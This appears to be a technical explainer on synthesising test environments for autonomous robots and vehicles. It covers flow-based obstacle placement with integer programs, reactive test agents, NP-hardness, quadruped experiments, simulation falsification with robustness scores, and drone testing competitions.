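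The tester can always use walls without giving up any sequence flow. Earlier and later segments meet only at waypoints, so a car that drives backwards along a kept segment still cannot get past a waypoint it hasn't visited. Every bypass path therefore includes a step between two neighbouring states that no kept route connects in either direction, and a wall there blocks the bypass without blocking a kept route. The integer program produces such a layout if it uses a single variable for both directions of a move and A_keep covers both directions.

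Walls do remove more moves overall, such as the drive from C back to B. A tester who wants to see whether a car wanders off after passing the waypoint may want to keep those moves. Walls may also be impossible to build in some places, such as across a road that other vehicles need, and the 2021 algorithm cannot exclude those places.

### How long it takes

Finding the bypass paths is quick, since each maximum-flow computation takes on the order of |V||E|² steps at worst for |V| states and |E| edges. A sequence of n waypoints and a goal has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to examine, or ten pairs for five waypoints. Finding the minimum-cut edges takes up to |V||E|³ steps, because the subroutine may have to compute a new maximum flow for every edge. On a five-by-five grid with 25 states and 80 directed edges, these bounds are 160,000 and 12.8 million steps, which a laptop can handle easily.

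The bottleneck is the list of routes to keep. To build it, the algorithm enumerates all the simple paths between consecutive waypoints (paths that never visit a state twice), and Badithela and Murray give the worst case as |V| factorial. For 25 states that is about 1.6 × 10²⁵. A grid has far fewer paths than this bound allows, because each cell has at most four neighbours, but the number still grows very fast:

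| Grid | Simple paths between opposite corners | Shortest paths between opposite corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 × 5 | 8,512 | 70 |
| 7 × 7 | 575,780,564 | 924 |

The algorithm then groups these paths into sets that carry the maximum flow and combines the sets across segments. If each of three segments has 100 possible sets, there are a million combinations, and the algorithm may have to solve an integer program for many of them before it finds one that keeps enough routes.

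One shortcut, based on the right-hand column, is to list only the sets of shortest paths that the Edmonds–Karp algorithm produces. It relies on an assumption, which Badithela and Murray offer as optional, that the best sequence flow can be built from those sets. The assumption often fails when a route has to take a detour to avoid an earlier segment. In one of the paper's grid examples, every shortest path on the second segment runs into the only set of shortest paths on the first. The paper's algorithm needs the full list to solve that grid, which takes three rounds.

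Badithela and Murray measured the average running time over 50 random grids for each setting. They tested the method with all paths on small grids, and with only the shortest paths on grids that satisfy the extra assumption. In both cases the average time grew exponentially with grid size. Restricting the list to shortest paths let them handle only slightly larger grids.

In some settings, the average computation time was higher for sequences with fewer waypoints. Badithela and Murray attribute this to the larger number of paths between two waypoints when fewer others are in the way. A tester therefore can't assume that a simpler test objective will need less computation time.

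They conclude that the algorithm is not practical for larger examples, which rules out most of the models a tester would want help with. A parking test with eight headings has 72 states even with only nine cells.

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Graebener and colleagues proved that a more general version is NP-hard by reducing 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, to it. But the 2021 algorithm is also slower than it needs to be, because it lists the possible routes before it starts to optimise. According to the thesis chapter, this enumeration is why the algorithm scales poorly. The later formulation uses flows on edges, so the solver doesn't need a list of routes.

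## Richer test objectives and environments that react

*Synthesizing Reactive Test Environments for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Graebener and colleagues at Caltech, 2023) replaced the 2021 algorithm's list of routes with flows on edges and let obstacles change during a run. In 2024, Graebener and others in the Caltech group recast the problem as a simpler integer program. Both versions work on a larger graph than the transition graph because they also track what the system has already done.

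### A graph with memory

*Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* uses a grid of three rows and five columns as an example. The robot starts at S and has to reach either goal marked G. The tester wants it to pass through at least one cell marked W on the way.

```
G  ·  W  ·  G
·  ·  ·  ·  ·
W  ·  S  ·  W
```

A robot next to a goal should be free to enter it if it has already visited a W, but not otherwise. The robot's position doesn't show whether it has visited one, so the tester also has to track its history.

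A small automaton can do this. For the test objective it has two states, "no W yet" and "W visited", and it switches when the robot enters a W. A similar automaton records whether the robot has reached its mission goal. In the *product graph*, each node is a cell combined with the current states of both automata. Most cells therefore appear twice:

```
before any W              after a W

G  ·     ·  G             G  ·  W  ·  G
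·  ·  ·  ·  ·             ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
   ·  S  ·                W  ·  ·  ·  W
```

The left copy has 12 nodes, because a robot standing on a W has visited one and so belongs in the right copy. The right copy has all 15, for a total of 27. A move into a W leads from the left copy to the right, and no move leads back.

On the product graph, a bypass path is any path that reaches a goal without leaving the left copy. This is the only kind of bypass to look for, however complicated the objective, instead of one kind for each pair of waypoints.

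Richer test objectives make the graph bigger. If the robot has to visit one, two or three places in any order, the combined automaton has 4, 8 or 16 states. With three rules of the form "if p happens, do q later", it has 68. In the worst case, the size of an automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The graph leaves out nodes that the robot can never reach, which helps a good deal in practice.

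The product graph also handles the corridor with a closed end, for which no fixed layout works. The middle cell appears twice in this graph, once for "closed end not visited" and once for "closed end visited". The tester blocks the move towards the goal in the first copy and leaves it open in the second, so the obstacle must be one that can open, such as a door, rather than a wall.

### The game of 2023

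Badithela and colleagues model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds. The tester leads by choosing which moves to block, and the system responds by sending as much flow as it can along paths that bypass the waypoints. The tester has to plan for this worst case because it can't predict the system's route, even though a real system isn't trying to avoid the waypoints.

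The game has three flows on the same graph: from the start to the nodes where the test objective is met, from those nodes to the goal, and from the start to the goal without touching them. The tester wants the smaller of the first two, F, to be large and the bypass flow to be zero. With t = 1/F and a penalty λ, the problem is

```
min over the tester's choices   max over the system's choices   t + λ · (bypass flow)
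```

Dividing all flows by F gives each edge a capacity of t. If the tester blocks edge e by an amount d(e), each of the three flows must satisfy d(e) + f(e) ≤ t. The flows don't share an edge's capacity, but a block reduces the capacity available to each of them by the same amount.

This formulation allows partial blocks, which have no physical meaning for a wall. Badithela and colleagues ignore the partial blocks and then check that no bypass flow remains. Ignoring them made no difference in their examples.

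That check is necessary because a large λ only penalizes bypass flow. *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* notes that the game can have solutions where some bypass flow remains, so even an optimal solution may fail to force the test objective.

The game was also slow to solve. In the preprint, Badithela, Graebener and colleagues (2022) had called their optimisation "efficiently solvable" and convex-concave, a property that would have allowed fast algorithms. The thesis chapter in effect retracts this. The best bypass flow is not a convex function of the tester's blocks, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this type of game. On two robot examples, the program that replaced the game was about a thousand times faster, although the chapter attributes much of that to the maturity of the commercial solver, Gurobi.

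The replacement came from an attempt to repair the game. Every maximum-flow problem has a dual, a matching minimisation problem that describes a cut. Replacing the system's maximisation with this dual removes the opponent and leaves a single minimisation. That problem contains products of unknowns, which make it hard to solve in general. But when the bypass flow is zero, the dual's unknowns for the edges coincide with the tester's blocks. Setting the two equal from the outset removes the products and makes zero bypass flow a constraint.

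### The program of 2024

The program has three groups of unknowns.

| Unknown | Values | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d(e) | 0 or 1 | 1 means that the tester blocks edge e of the product graph |
| f(e) | 0 to 1 | flow along edge e |
| μ(v) | 0 to 1 | the side of the cut on which node v lies |

Call a node *intermediate* if the test objective is met there but the robot has not yet reached its goal. On the example grid, these are the 13 nodes of the right copy that are not goals. With |E| for the number of edges and F for the total flow from start to goal, the program reads:

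```
maximise    F − (1/|E|) · (sum of all d)

subject to  d(e) = 0                  for moves the tester cannot block
            flow in = flow out        at every node except start and goals
            d(e) + f(e) ≤ 1           for every edge e
            μ(start) − μ(goal) ≥ 1
            d(u→v) ≥ μ(u) − μ(v)      for edges that touch no intermediate node
            the system can still see a way to its goal
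```

The two lines with μ rule out every bypass, that is, every path from the start to the goal that avoids the intermediate nodes. They force μ to be 1 at the start and 0 at the goal, so the drops in μ along any such path add up to 1. Each drop is at most the d of its edge, so the d values along the path add up to at least 1. Since each d is 0 or 1, the tester must have blocked at least one edge on the path.

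On the example grid, one optimal solution gives these values of μ in the left copy:

```
0  0  W  1  0
0  1  1  1  0
W  1  1  1  W
```

The tester puts a wall wherever a 1 meets a 0, which takes four walls. The robot has three ways out of S, and each leads through a different W to a goal, so the flow is 3.

The second term of the objective stays below 1 while any flow remains, so the program never trades a unit of flow for fewer obstacles. The number of blocked edges only affects the choice between layouts with the same flow.

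The last constraint ensures that the goal looks reachable to the robot. Suppose doors block every route to the goal until the robot has visited a waypoint, and open afterwards. The product graph contains a route, but a robot that doesn't know about the waypoint sees none and may reasonably stop. For each possible history and each node at which the test can enter that history, the program therefore applies all the blocks that can be active with it and requires at least one route to the goal.

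Any solution that satisfies the constraints, even one found by stopping the solver early, guarantees that no bypass exists and that the robot has a visible route as long as it has not made a wrong move. Only an optimal solution also guarantees the largest flow. That flow counts routes in the product graph, where two routes may use the same stretch of floor if the robot crosses it with different histories. A flow of 2 here is therefore not directly comparable with a sequence flow of 2 in the 2021 method.

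Floras, an open-source Python package from the same group, solves the example grid in about 0.05 seconds. The objective value is 2.805, which is the flow of 3 minus the fraction of edges blocked (30 of 154). The package's requested citation is the preprint of April 2024. Murray's group lists the paper by Graebener and colleagues as submitted to *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, but it still lists the paper by Badithela and colleagues as submitted too, although that one appeared at a 2023 conference. The listing is therefore poor evidence of whether the journal has accepted the later paper.

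### Static layouts as a special case

A wall stays in place regardless of the robot's history. To get a static layout, the program adds the rule that a move blocked in one copy must be blocked in every copy.

This is why the four walls on the example grid become 14 blocked edges, the number that *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* reports. Three of the walls each count four times, once per direction in each of the two copies. The fourth wall is beside a goal and counts only twice, because the robot never leaves a goal. Floras gets 30 because it keeps tracking the robot after the robot reaches a goal, which adds more copies.

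The rule makes the check on visible routes unnecessary. Because the walls never change, the robot can see any route in the product graph from the start. But the rule also makes the program much longer. A layout for a simulated Mars mission had 13,178 yes-or-no variables and 1,646,480 constraints, presumably because the program writes a separate equation for each pair of copies. Gurobi removes many of the variables and constraints before the search begins. On the example grid, it reduced 154 yes-or-no variables to 15 and 1,558 constraints to 87.

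As written, the rule links edges that represent the same move between the same system states. If the state includes a quantity such as fuel, a wall could block a robot with five units but not one with four, so the tester has to link edges by position instead. The thesis chapter doesn't state this, but its refuelling example must do something similar, since it translates 199 blocked edges into eight walls.

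In that example, the robot starts with at most ten units of fuel, uses one per move and can refill in the bottom right corner. The hidden objective is to bring it into the lower three rows with less than two units left. The program found the best layout in 0.87 seconds. An empty tank would also satisfy the hidden objective, but it would break the robot's own rules. The layout still lets the robot refuel with one unit to spare. A person would have trouble finding such a layout by hand, because the effect of a wall depends on how much fuel the robot has used before reaching it.

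The more serious cost of staying static is that some objectives become impossible and others leave the robot less choice.

### One objective, three kinds of environment

Badithela and colleagues designed a test that shows the difference well. A four-legged robot has to leave a laboratory, pick up a toy beaver in the corridor and bring it back. The laboratory has two doors. The tester wants the robot to visit both, in either order, and can only open and close doors. In the graph, d₁ and d₂ are the places just inside the doors, p₁ and p₂ the places just outside, and b is the beaver:

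```
start → d₁ or d₂          d₁ ↔ d₂
d₁ → b                    d₂ → b
b → p₁ or p₂              p₁ ↔ p₂
p₁ → finish               p₂ → finish
```

These seven states become 15 nodes once the graph records which doors the robot has visited.

**Static obstacles.** If the tester leaves both doors open, the robot can use the same one twice. If the tester closes one for the whole test, the robot has no reason to go near it. With ordinary doors, then, no static test exists, as the thesis chapter says of this example. But one does exist on the chapter's graph, where leaving through a door and returning through it are separate moves. The tester could permanently block d₁ → b and p₂ → finish, which would make each door one-way. The robot would then have to go out through door 2 and come back through door 1, and the flow would be 1.

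**Obstacles that open and close.** The solution lets the robot leave through any door and closes that door before the robot returns. The flow is 2, and the solution blocks only two edges in the product graph. The tester can shut the door as soon as the robot's history changes or wait until the robot is in front of it. The robot faces the same restrictions when it chooses in either case.

The tester can also use a second robot, the test agent, to block the tested robot's way. In *Maze 2*, another experiment from the thesis chapter, the objective is again for the tested robot to visit two places in any order. The test agent can move along the middle row and middle column of a grid, and it blocks the goal until the tested robot has visited both places. The flow is again 2. The tester could have added fixed obstacles, but the solution did not use any.

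An agent is more realistic than a door that shuts by itself in an open field, but it is harder to plan for because it can only be in one cell at a time and needs time to move between cells. The program therefore adds a small penalty for each cell the agent would have to occupy. A separate tool then tries to build a strategy for the agent from a list of requirements. When the tested robot is about to make a blocked move, the agent must stand in the cell the robot would enter. It must stay out of other neighbouring cells, so that it blocks only what was planned, and must never walk into the robot. It also must not linger where it cuts off every route, since the robot would then have no reason to keep going.

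Sometimes no strategy meets all these requirements, so the method uses a repair loop:

1. Solve the program to get a set of blocked edges.
2. Try to build a strategy with which the agent blocks exactly those edges.
3. If no strategy exists, add a constraint that demands at least one blocked edge outside the failed set, and return to step 1.

In the *Maze 1* example, the agent can only walk up the middle column or stay still, and the tester wants the robot to visit three places. One rejected plan required the agent to stand in front of the robot. If the agent had stayed there, the robot would have seen no way to the goal and no reason to turn round, but if the agent had stepped aside, the robot would have walked straight to the goal and missed a place. The loop rejected four plans before it found one that worked. Building the agent's strategy took 100 seconds, while the optimisation took about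 a thousandth of a second.

The loop discards plans that the agent can't carry out, so the plan that works may have a smaller flow than the best plan with doors. If the loop runs out of plans, it reports that no test with this agent exists.

### Why the problem is hard

The NP-hardness proof in the thesis chapter covers both static and changing obstacles. It shows that any fast method for solving the layout problem could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or".

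The proof turns each clause into a small piece of graph that leads from node s₀ to node s₁. Every variable x gets a direct path, and also a detour if x appears in the clause. The nodes W and W′ are waypoints.

```
always:                             s₀ → x → s₁
if "x" appears in the clause:       s₀ → x → W → s₁
if "not x" appears in the clause:   s₀ → W′ → x → s₁
```

The direct path is a bypass, so the tester must block one of its two edges. Blocking x → s₁ leaves only the detour through W and represents "x is true". Blocking s₀ → x leaves only the detour through W′ and represents "x is false". The system can therefore get from s₀ to s₁ exactly when the chosen values make the clause true.

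Joining the pieces for all the clauses end to end ensures that a route from start to goal exists only if every clause holds. Under the rule for static obstacles, the tester must treat x the same way in every piece, just as a variable must have the same value in every clause. With n variables and m clauses, a valid layout with at most n × m blocked edges exists if and only if the formula can be true.

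The result justifies using an integer program but is less informative about actual test courses. The proof takes the graph and its linked edges as given, and doesn't construct a robot and an objective that would produce them.

The chapter argues that it also doesn't work well to skip the program and derive the whole test from a temporal-logic formula with the tool that builds the agent's strategy. For a static layout, the tool would need a state for every combination of blocked moves, and it can't maximise flow. When the group tried this on a small grid, the tool returned a layout that satisfied the formula but was useless as a test because it made the robot's task impossible.

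### How long it takes

The thesis chapter measures running times on random grids, with 20 instances per setting, on an Apple M2 Pro laptop chip. The table gives the mean time in seconds. Where the solver did not always find a valid solution, a percentage shows how often it did.

| Objective | Obstacles | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| visit one place | static | 8 | 54 | 60 | 60 |
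| visit one place | changing | 6 | 65 | 67 | 69 |
| visit three places | static | 53 | 60 | 82 | 265 (80%) |
| visit three places | changing | 22 | 84 | 171 | 318 |
| trigger three rules | static | 37 | 111 | 420 (55%) | 556 (10%) |
| trigger three rules | changing | 53 | 331 (90%) | 585 (15%) | 600 (0%) |

The many values near 60 come from the stopping rule. The solver had ten minutes to find any valid solution and one more minute to prove that it had the best one. Where the mean is 60 seconds, the solver usually found a solution almost at once and spent the whole extra minute on the proof. These solutions force the objective, but they may not leave the robot as much freedom as possible. According to the chapter, the solver often finds the best solution well before it can prove that no better one exists.

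The length of the objective affects difficulty more than the size of the grid. The solver has little trouble with a 20 × 20 grid when there is one place to visit, but it fails on most 15 × 15 grids when the objective has three rules of the form "if p happens, do q later". Building the product graph alone for three rules on a 20 × 20 grid takes another 869 seconds, though the group's Python code was not optimized for speed. Adding forbidden cells to the mission makes little difference.

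The experiment also excluded every random grid for which the solver showed that no test exists, so the table doesn't measure how often a tester would ask for an impossible test.

This is still a large improvement on the 2021 algorithm. A grid of 400 cells is enough for a robot in a building or a section of a test course, but not for a city district or for a model that also includes speed, heading and several other vehicles.

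### The experiments with two quadrupeds

The group ran its tests on Unitree A1 robots, which are four-legged and about the size of a dog. One robot was the system under test, and in some experiments a second served as the test agent.

| Test | What the robot was told | Hidden objective | Environment | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver rescue | fetch the beaver and return to the laboratory | visit both doors | doors that close | the door it left by was closed on its return, so it used the other |
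| Motion primitives | reach the beaver in the corridor | jump, lie down and stand | three doors with signal lights | it stood at the middle door and jumped and stood at the left one, but the lights turned red; it lay down at the right one and got through |
| Mars exploration | reach the goal, drop off any samples, never run out of fuel | collect rock and ice, and get too low on fuel to reach the goal directly | walls | it collected both samples, refuelled twice, dropped them off and reached the goal |
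| Patrolling | reach the goal without running out of fuel | get too low on fuel to reach the goal directly | one fixed obstacle and a second robot | the second robot blocked the middle column until the first had to refuel, then let it pass |
| Maze 2 | reach the goal | visit two places | a second robot | it visited one place, was blocked twice, visited the other and reached the goal |

The Mars test shows how walls can produce a long sequence without any moving parts. The robot started in the bottom left corner with a full tank and a rock sample close by. The walls forced it to use the refuelling station in the top right corner at least once, and it couldn't get there on its remaining fuel without crossing the ice cell. Picking up the samples then required it to drop them off. The layout on the floor was valid but more restrictive than necessary, with a flow of 1. The best layout, which the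 solver found in about 47 seconds, has a flow of 2.

These runs are good evidence that the computed environments can steer a real robot through situations it was not told about. They provide no evidence that the tests catch faults, because the robots' planners coped with every situation the chapter describes and no experiment ran a deliberately faulty planner on the same course.

*Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018) instead has the tester specify a kind of fault. The method then computes a test that adapts to the system's responses and is guaranteed to reveal the fault if the system has it. On a safety-critical component of a real satellite, the tests could detect bugs that random testing rarely finds. But the tester has to describe the fault in terms of the system's outputs, which, according to the thesis chapter, becomes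 unmanageable when a failure involves many outputs at once. If a robot refuels too late because of a decision it made twenty moves earlier, the low tank is probably easier to specify than the earlier decision.

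## Searching for failing layouts in simulation

For many systems, nobody can write down a useful transition graph. For example, if a neural network steers a car directly from laser scans, the car's next move depends on the exact scan, and there are far too many possible scans to list. The tester can still simulate the car with different obstacle layouts and watch what it does. Simulation alone doesn't let the tester compute a layout that forces a chosen behaviour, but the tester can search for a layout in which the system fails, which is called falsification.

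### The search loop

1. Write a layout as a list of numbers. Two rectangular obstacles on flat ground take ten: a length, a width, two coordinates and a rotation angle for each.
2. Run the system in that layout in the simulator.
3. Score the run, with lower numbers for runs that came closer to failure.
4. Use the scores so far to propose a new layout and return to step 2. Stop at the first failure, or when the budget of simulations runs out.

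Most tools also check each layout before they simulate it. Obstacles must not overlap, a road must not cross itself, and the system must still have some way to reach its goal. Without this last check, the search would soon return layouts where a car fails only because a wall blocks every route.

Many older falsification tools vary a signal, such as the position of the car in front or a patient's blood glucose level. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't suit a system that steers by camera or laser, because its sensor readings depend on where it has already driven. Its method varies the environment instead and lets the simulator produce the readings. A static layout is a natural input for this kind of search.

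Simulation takes up most of the search time. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) say in *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems* that a single run takes several minutes, so a good search method needs few runs.

### The robustness score

Suppose the requirement is "stay more than 1 m from obstacles after the gate". At each step after the gate, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 m. The run's robustness score is the smallest margin, because a single violation breaks an "always" rule. The table shows one run before and one after the tester moves an obstacle.

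| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance, first layout (m) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | |
| Margin | +2.0 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +1.4 | **+0.2** |
| Distance, obstacle moved (m) | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | |
| Margin | +1.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +1.1 | **−0.1** |

The first run meets the requirement and the second breaks it. The first run's score also means that any run whose distances all differ from those of the first by less than 0.2 m would meet the requirement.

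The same idea extends to other temporal-logic formulas. "Always" and "and" take the smallest value, "eventually" and "or" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. "If p then q" means "not p, or q", so its score is the larger of −p and q. Falsification tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach compute these kinds of scores and search for cases where they fall below zero.

### Why the score can mislead a search for sequences

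The rule in the example applies only after the car passes the gate. If the simulator records only whether the car passed, a car that never reaches the gate meets the rule automatically, and its run gets the same high score whether it stops 20 m short or half a metre short. The optimiser then has no slope to follow, so it can only try layouts at random until one brings the car through.

The tester can fix this by replacing the yes-or-no result with the car's remaining distance to the gate. If the clearance margins are smaller than these distances, the two runs score 20 and 0.5, and the search can favour layouts that bring the car closer to the gate. But a sequence with five events needs five such distances, and some events have no obvious distance. The tester can also search within a computed layout that already forces the car through the gate.

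Failures that consist of repetition are harder to score. A car that never finishes parking may never come within a metre of anything, so its clearance score stays well above zero. Counting its returns to the same position helps only a little, because the count is a whole number and small changes to the layout often leave it unchanged.

A different problem appears when a requirement has several parts in different units. Suppose the car must also stay below 30 km/h after the gate. In the first run, the clearance margin is 0.2 and the top speed is 18 km/h, which gives a speed margin of 12. The overall score is the smaller margin, 0.2. If another layout raises the top speed to 29 km/h without changing the clearance, the score remains 0.2, even though the car is now within 1 km/h of the limit.

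Measuring clearance in centimetres can hide changes in clearance instead. The clearance margin becomes 20 and the overall score is 12, so an obstacle could come 8 cm closer without changing the score. Dividing each margin by its own limit gives 0.2 for clearance and 0.4 for speed in the first run, and 0.2 and 0.03 in the second. The overall score now drops from 0.2 to 0.03 because of the dangerous speed in the second run. The choice of scale is still a judgement about how a metre compares with a kilometre per hour, and it affects which failures the search finds first.

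These problems also affect optimisers that assume a smooth score. In their review of the field, Elimelech and colleagues note that performance can drop significantly on composite requirements, and that one remedy is to use expert knowledge to split these requirements up. Their own method accepts any measure of closeness to failure, smooth or not.

### Which search method fits

| Method | How it proposes the next test | When it fits |
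| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy sampling | draws a batch from a probability distribution, keeps the lowest-scoring tests, fits the distribution to them and draws again | a few continuous parameters, and runs cheap enough for large batches |
| Bayesian optimisation | fits a statistical model that predicts the score from the layout, then tests where the model is most promising | expensive runs, a smooth score and a fixed, fairly small number of parameters |
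| Evolutionary search | changes and recombines the best tests found so far | discrete choices, layouts with a complicated structure, and almost any score |
| Tree search over partial runs | extends a simulated run a little at a time and branches where something could happen differently | disturbances during the run, and a simulator that can return to an earlier moment |
| Reinforcement learning | trains a tester's policy to choose the next disturbance from the current situation | long series of choices, and enough cheap runs for training |

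Cross-entropy sampling can, for example, search for failures caused by one obstacle in a 100 m corridor. The first batch of runs places the obstacle anywhere in the corridor. If the ten worst runs out of a hundred all have it between 60 m and 75 m, the next batch concentrates there. But if failures occur near both 20 m and 70 m, a distribution with one peak may lose one of these regions, or settle between them and miss both.

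A tree search can stop as soon as a partial run breaks the requirement. This suits rules such as "never hit anything" but not "eventually park", which no partial run can break. Elimelech and colleagues point out this restriction in existing planning-based methods. It is important here because many failure sequences consist of never completing a task.

In *Model-Based Policy Synthesis and Test-Case Generation for Autonomous Systems*, Gu and Enoiu also use reinforcement learning, in their case to generate paths for a controller to track. A model checker verifies that each path carries out the mission plan. A test fails if the controller strays from the path by more than its tolerance and doesn't recover in time. Because the tests are trajectories rather than layouts, they check how well a vehicle follows a plan but not whether it chooses a sensible way around an obstacle.

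### Fixed layouts and disturbances during the run

Some falsifiers search over not fixed layouts but disturbances that occur during the run, such as a gust of wind at the fourth second or a sudden stop by another driver. This may reveal failures that depend on when an event happens, but a tester would have trouble staging an event with that timing on a track, whereas a fixed layout is easy to rebuild.

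Monte Carlo tree search can look for either failing sequences or failing layouts. In TUMB, a drone-testing tool that uses it, each level of the search tree adds an obstacle rather than extending a flight, so every test it produces is a fixed layout.

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) combine a chosen sequence with a search over disturbances. They tested the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system that sorts situations into 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. They extracted 80 possible scene transitions from the code, including transitions from a scene to itself. Each test takes the car through chosen transitions, while an evolutionary search changes where other vehicles are and how they move.

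The tool counts collisions, cars that stop moving and incomplete missions. It found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests, or about one in 40. Kim and colleagues grouped these into 156 distinct cases, then traced them to 15 root causes. They patched four of the causes, and the failures they had caused disappeared. Many failures can evidently come from a few faults, so raw failure counts are a poor way to compare tools.

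### Evolving roads and rooms

Researchers developed much of evolutionary layout generation on the simple task of making a road that causes a lane-keeping car to leave its lane. AsFault, an early tool by Gambi and colleagues, builds roads by joining segments end to end. It varies these roads by replacing a segment at random or combining parts of two roads, and it favours those that push the car further from the lane centre. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021) used AsFault's roads with two driving programs that had perfect knowledge of the road. Tests with such programs can expose bad planning or control, but not errors in how a camera reads lane markings.

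AmbieGen, the framework by Humeniuk and colleagues, writes each layout as a table. The columns are parts of the environment and the rows are their properties. A road might look like this:

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length (m) | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Turn (degrees, left is positive) | 0 | 60 | −45 |

A mutation might change the 60 to 80, and a crossover might take the first column from this road and the rest from another. Humeniuk and colleagues used the same kind of table to represent a room with obstacles and a thermostat's temperature schedule.

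Even a small change can produce an invalid road. If the second segment turns by 80 degrees instead of 60, the rest of the road rotates by 20 degrees and may cross an earlier stretch. AsFault then retries the operation, with an increasing chance of giving up. Frenetic, another evolutionary generator, describes a road by its curvature and searches for roads that bring the car close to the edge. Its successor, FreneticV, produces fewer invalid roads, according to *SensoDat* (2024), a data set of simulated drives.

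A search that optimises only for failures tends to produce many copies of the same sharp bend. AmbieGen therefore uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that can optimise two objectives at once. The objectives are how far the system departs from its expected behaviour and how different the layout is from a reference layout. AmbieGen measures this difference with the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of elements that two sets have in common. For example, two roads of three segments that share one segment have five different segments between them, so their distance is 0.8. The algorithm favours layouts that no other layout beats on both objectives.

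To save time, AmbieGen guides the search with a simplified model of the system and runs only the resulting tests in the full simulator. In two hours, it found on average 9 failures of a robot avoiding obstacles and 14 of a car keeping its lane. It found more severe tests than random search did with the same number of evaluations. Adding the diversity objective made the tests more varied and about equally severe. A drawback of the simplified model is that if it omits skidding, for example, it can't guide the search towards roads on which the car skids.

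DeepJanus, by Riccio and Tonella, searches for pairs of similar roads where the car handles one and fails on the other. Each pair shows a developer roughly where the car's ability ends, which a single extreme road does not.

*Learned test generators* replace the hand-written mutations with a neural network that produces new tests. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) describes WOGAN, which repeatedly trains such a network on the results of earlier runs so that it learns to produce inputs likely to cause failures. This resembles cross-entropy sampling, but a network can represent a much more complicated distribution.

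Peltomäki and Porres built one of their benchmarks from AmbieGen's simplified car, which is a single point following a road without lanes. The car fails if it gets more than 4.40 units from the road. Uniform random search, run 50 times with 300 simulations each, found a failure in fewer than 20% of the runs. This implies that fewer than about one valid road in 1,300 makes the car fail. A benchmark like this can be used to rank search methods, but its failure rate can't be applied to real cars, because Peltomäki and Porres chose the limit to make the problem hard.

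*Modelling and Search-Based Testing of Robot Controllers Using Enzymatic Numerical P Systems* (2023) scales down AmbieGen's roads to test E-puck, a small wheeled robot, in a different simulator. *RoadGen* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) assembles whole road networks from eight types of adjustable components. It is designed to produce varied roads rather than to find failures of a particular car, so its roads don't depend on the car being tested.

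Generating realistic layouts remains difficult. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, gives the example of a restaurant, which AmbieGen would describe by the size of the room and the size and position of obstacles. The survey suggests a dedicated floor-plan language for finer control over details such as the arrangement of tables and chairs.

The competitions for self-driving cars have moved on to managing existing tests. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in selecting tests. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (2026) reports on a contest in putting them in a useful order, in which one tool was entered.

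### The drone competitions

Drone testing now provides the most direct comparison of layout generators. The task in the UAV Testing Competition's *Competition Overview* is to place static obstacles in the path of a drone running PX4-Avoidance, an open-source obstacle-avoidance system, so that the drone crashes or flies unsafely.

*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first edition. A layout could contain up to four boxes, each described by its size, position and rotation. The boxes had to stand on the ground inside a given rectangle without overlapping, rise above the drone's flight height and leave a physically possible route. Each tool could run 200 simulations on each of six missions, with a time limit of 500 seconds per flight.

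A flight earned 5 points if the drone came within 0.25 m of an obstacle, 2 points below 1 m, 1 point below 1.5 m and nothing otherwise. The organisers averaged the points over repeated flights and calculated

score = 10 × average points / (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes)

A crash after four minutes scores about 3.1 with two obstacles and about 0.8 with four. The formula favours simple, short tests, which are easier to build and understand. It also penalises failures that need a long series of obstacles.

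Finally, the organisers reduced the total if many flights followed almost the same path. The table gives the official result. Its last column is based on a later recalculation for three of the missions in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026). It counts how many of the evaluated layouts, at most 20 per mission, actually brought the drone within 1.5 m.

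| Tool | Search method | Layouts reported, from up to 1,200 simulations | Official score | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WOGAN-UAV | learned generator | 414 | 53.69 | 30 of 60 |
| TUMB | Monte Carlo tree search over obstacles | 707 | 52.00 | 25 of 60 |
| CAMBA | mutation guided by earlier flights | 234 | 41.11 | 8 of 51 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | search for failures of different kinds | 83 | 21.31 | 14 of 32 |
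| AmbieGen | evolution guided by a route planner | 358 | 18.47 | 21 of 60 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | greedy search | 43 | 9.67 | not available |
| TAIiST | large language model | 88 | 5.81 | 19 of 24 |

TUMB reported a failing layout for more than half of its simulations, but fewer than half of its evaluated layouts were confirmed as failures. This may be because the same layout doesn't always produce the same flight in the simulator. TAIiST came last but had the highest share of confirmed failures. Counting failures per budget is therefore meaningful only if someone reruns the failing layouts.

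AmbieGen's search, which achieved a modest result, assumed that a layout is harder if a route planner needs a longer path through it. But a drone can handle a long detour well and still clip a corner on a short one.

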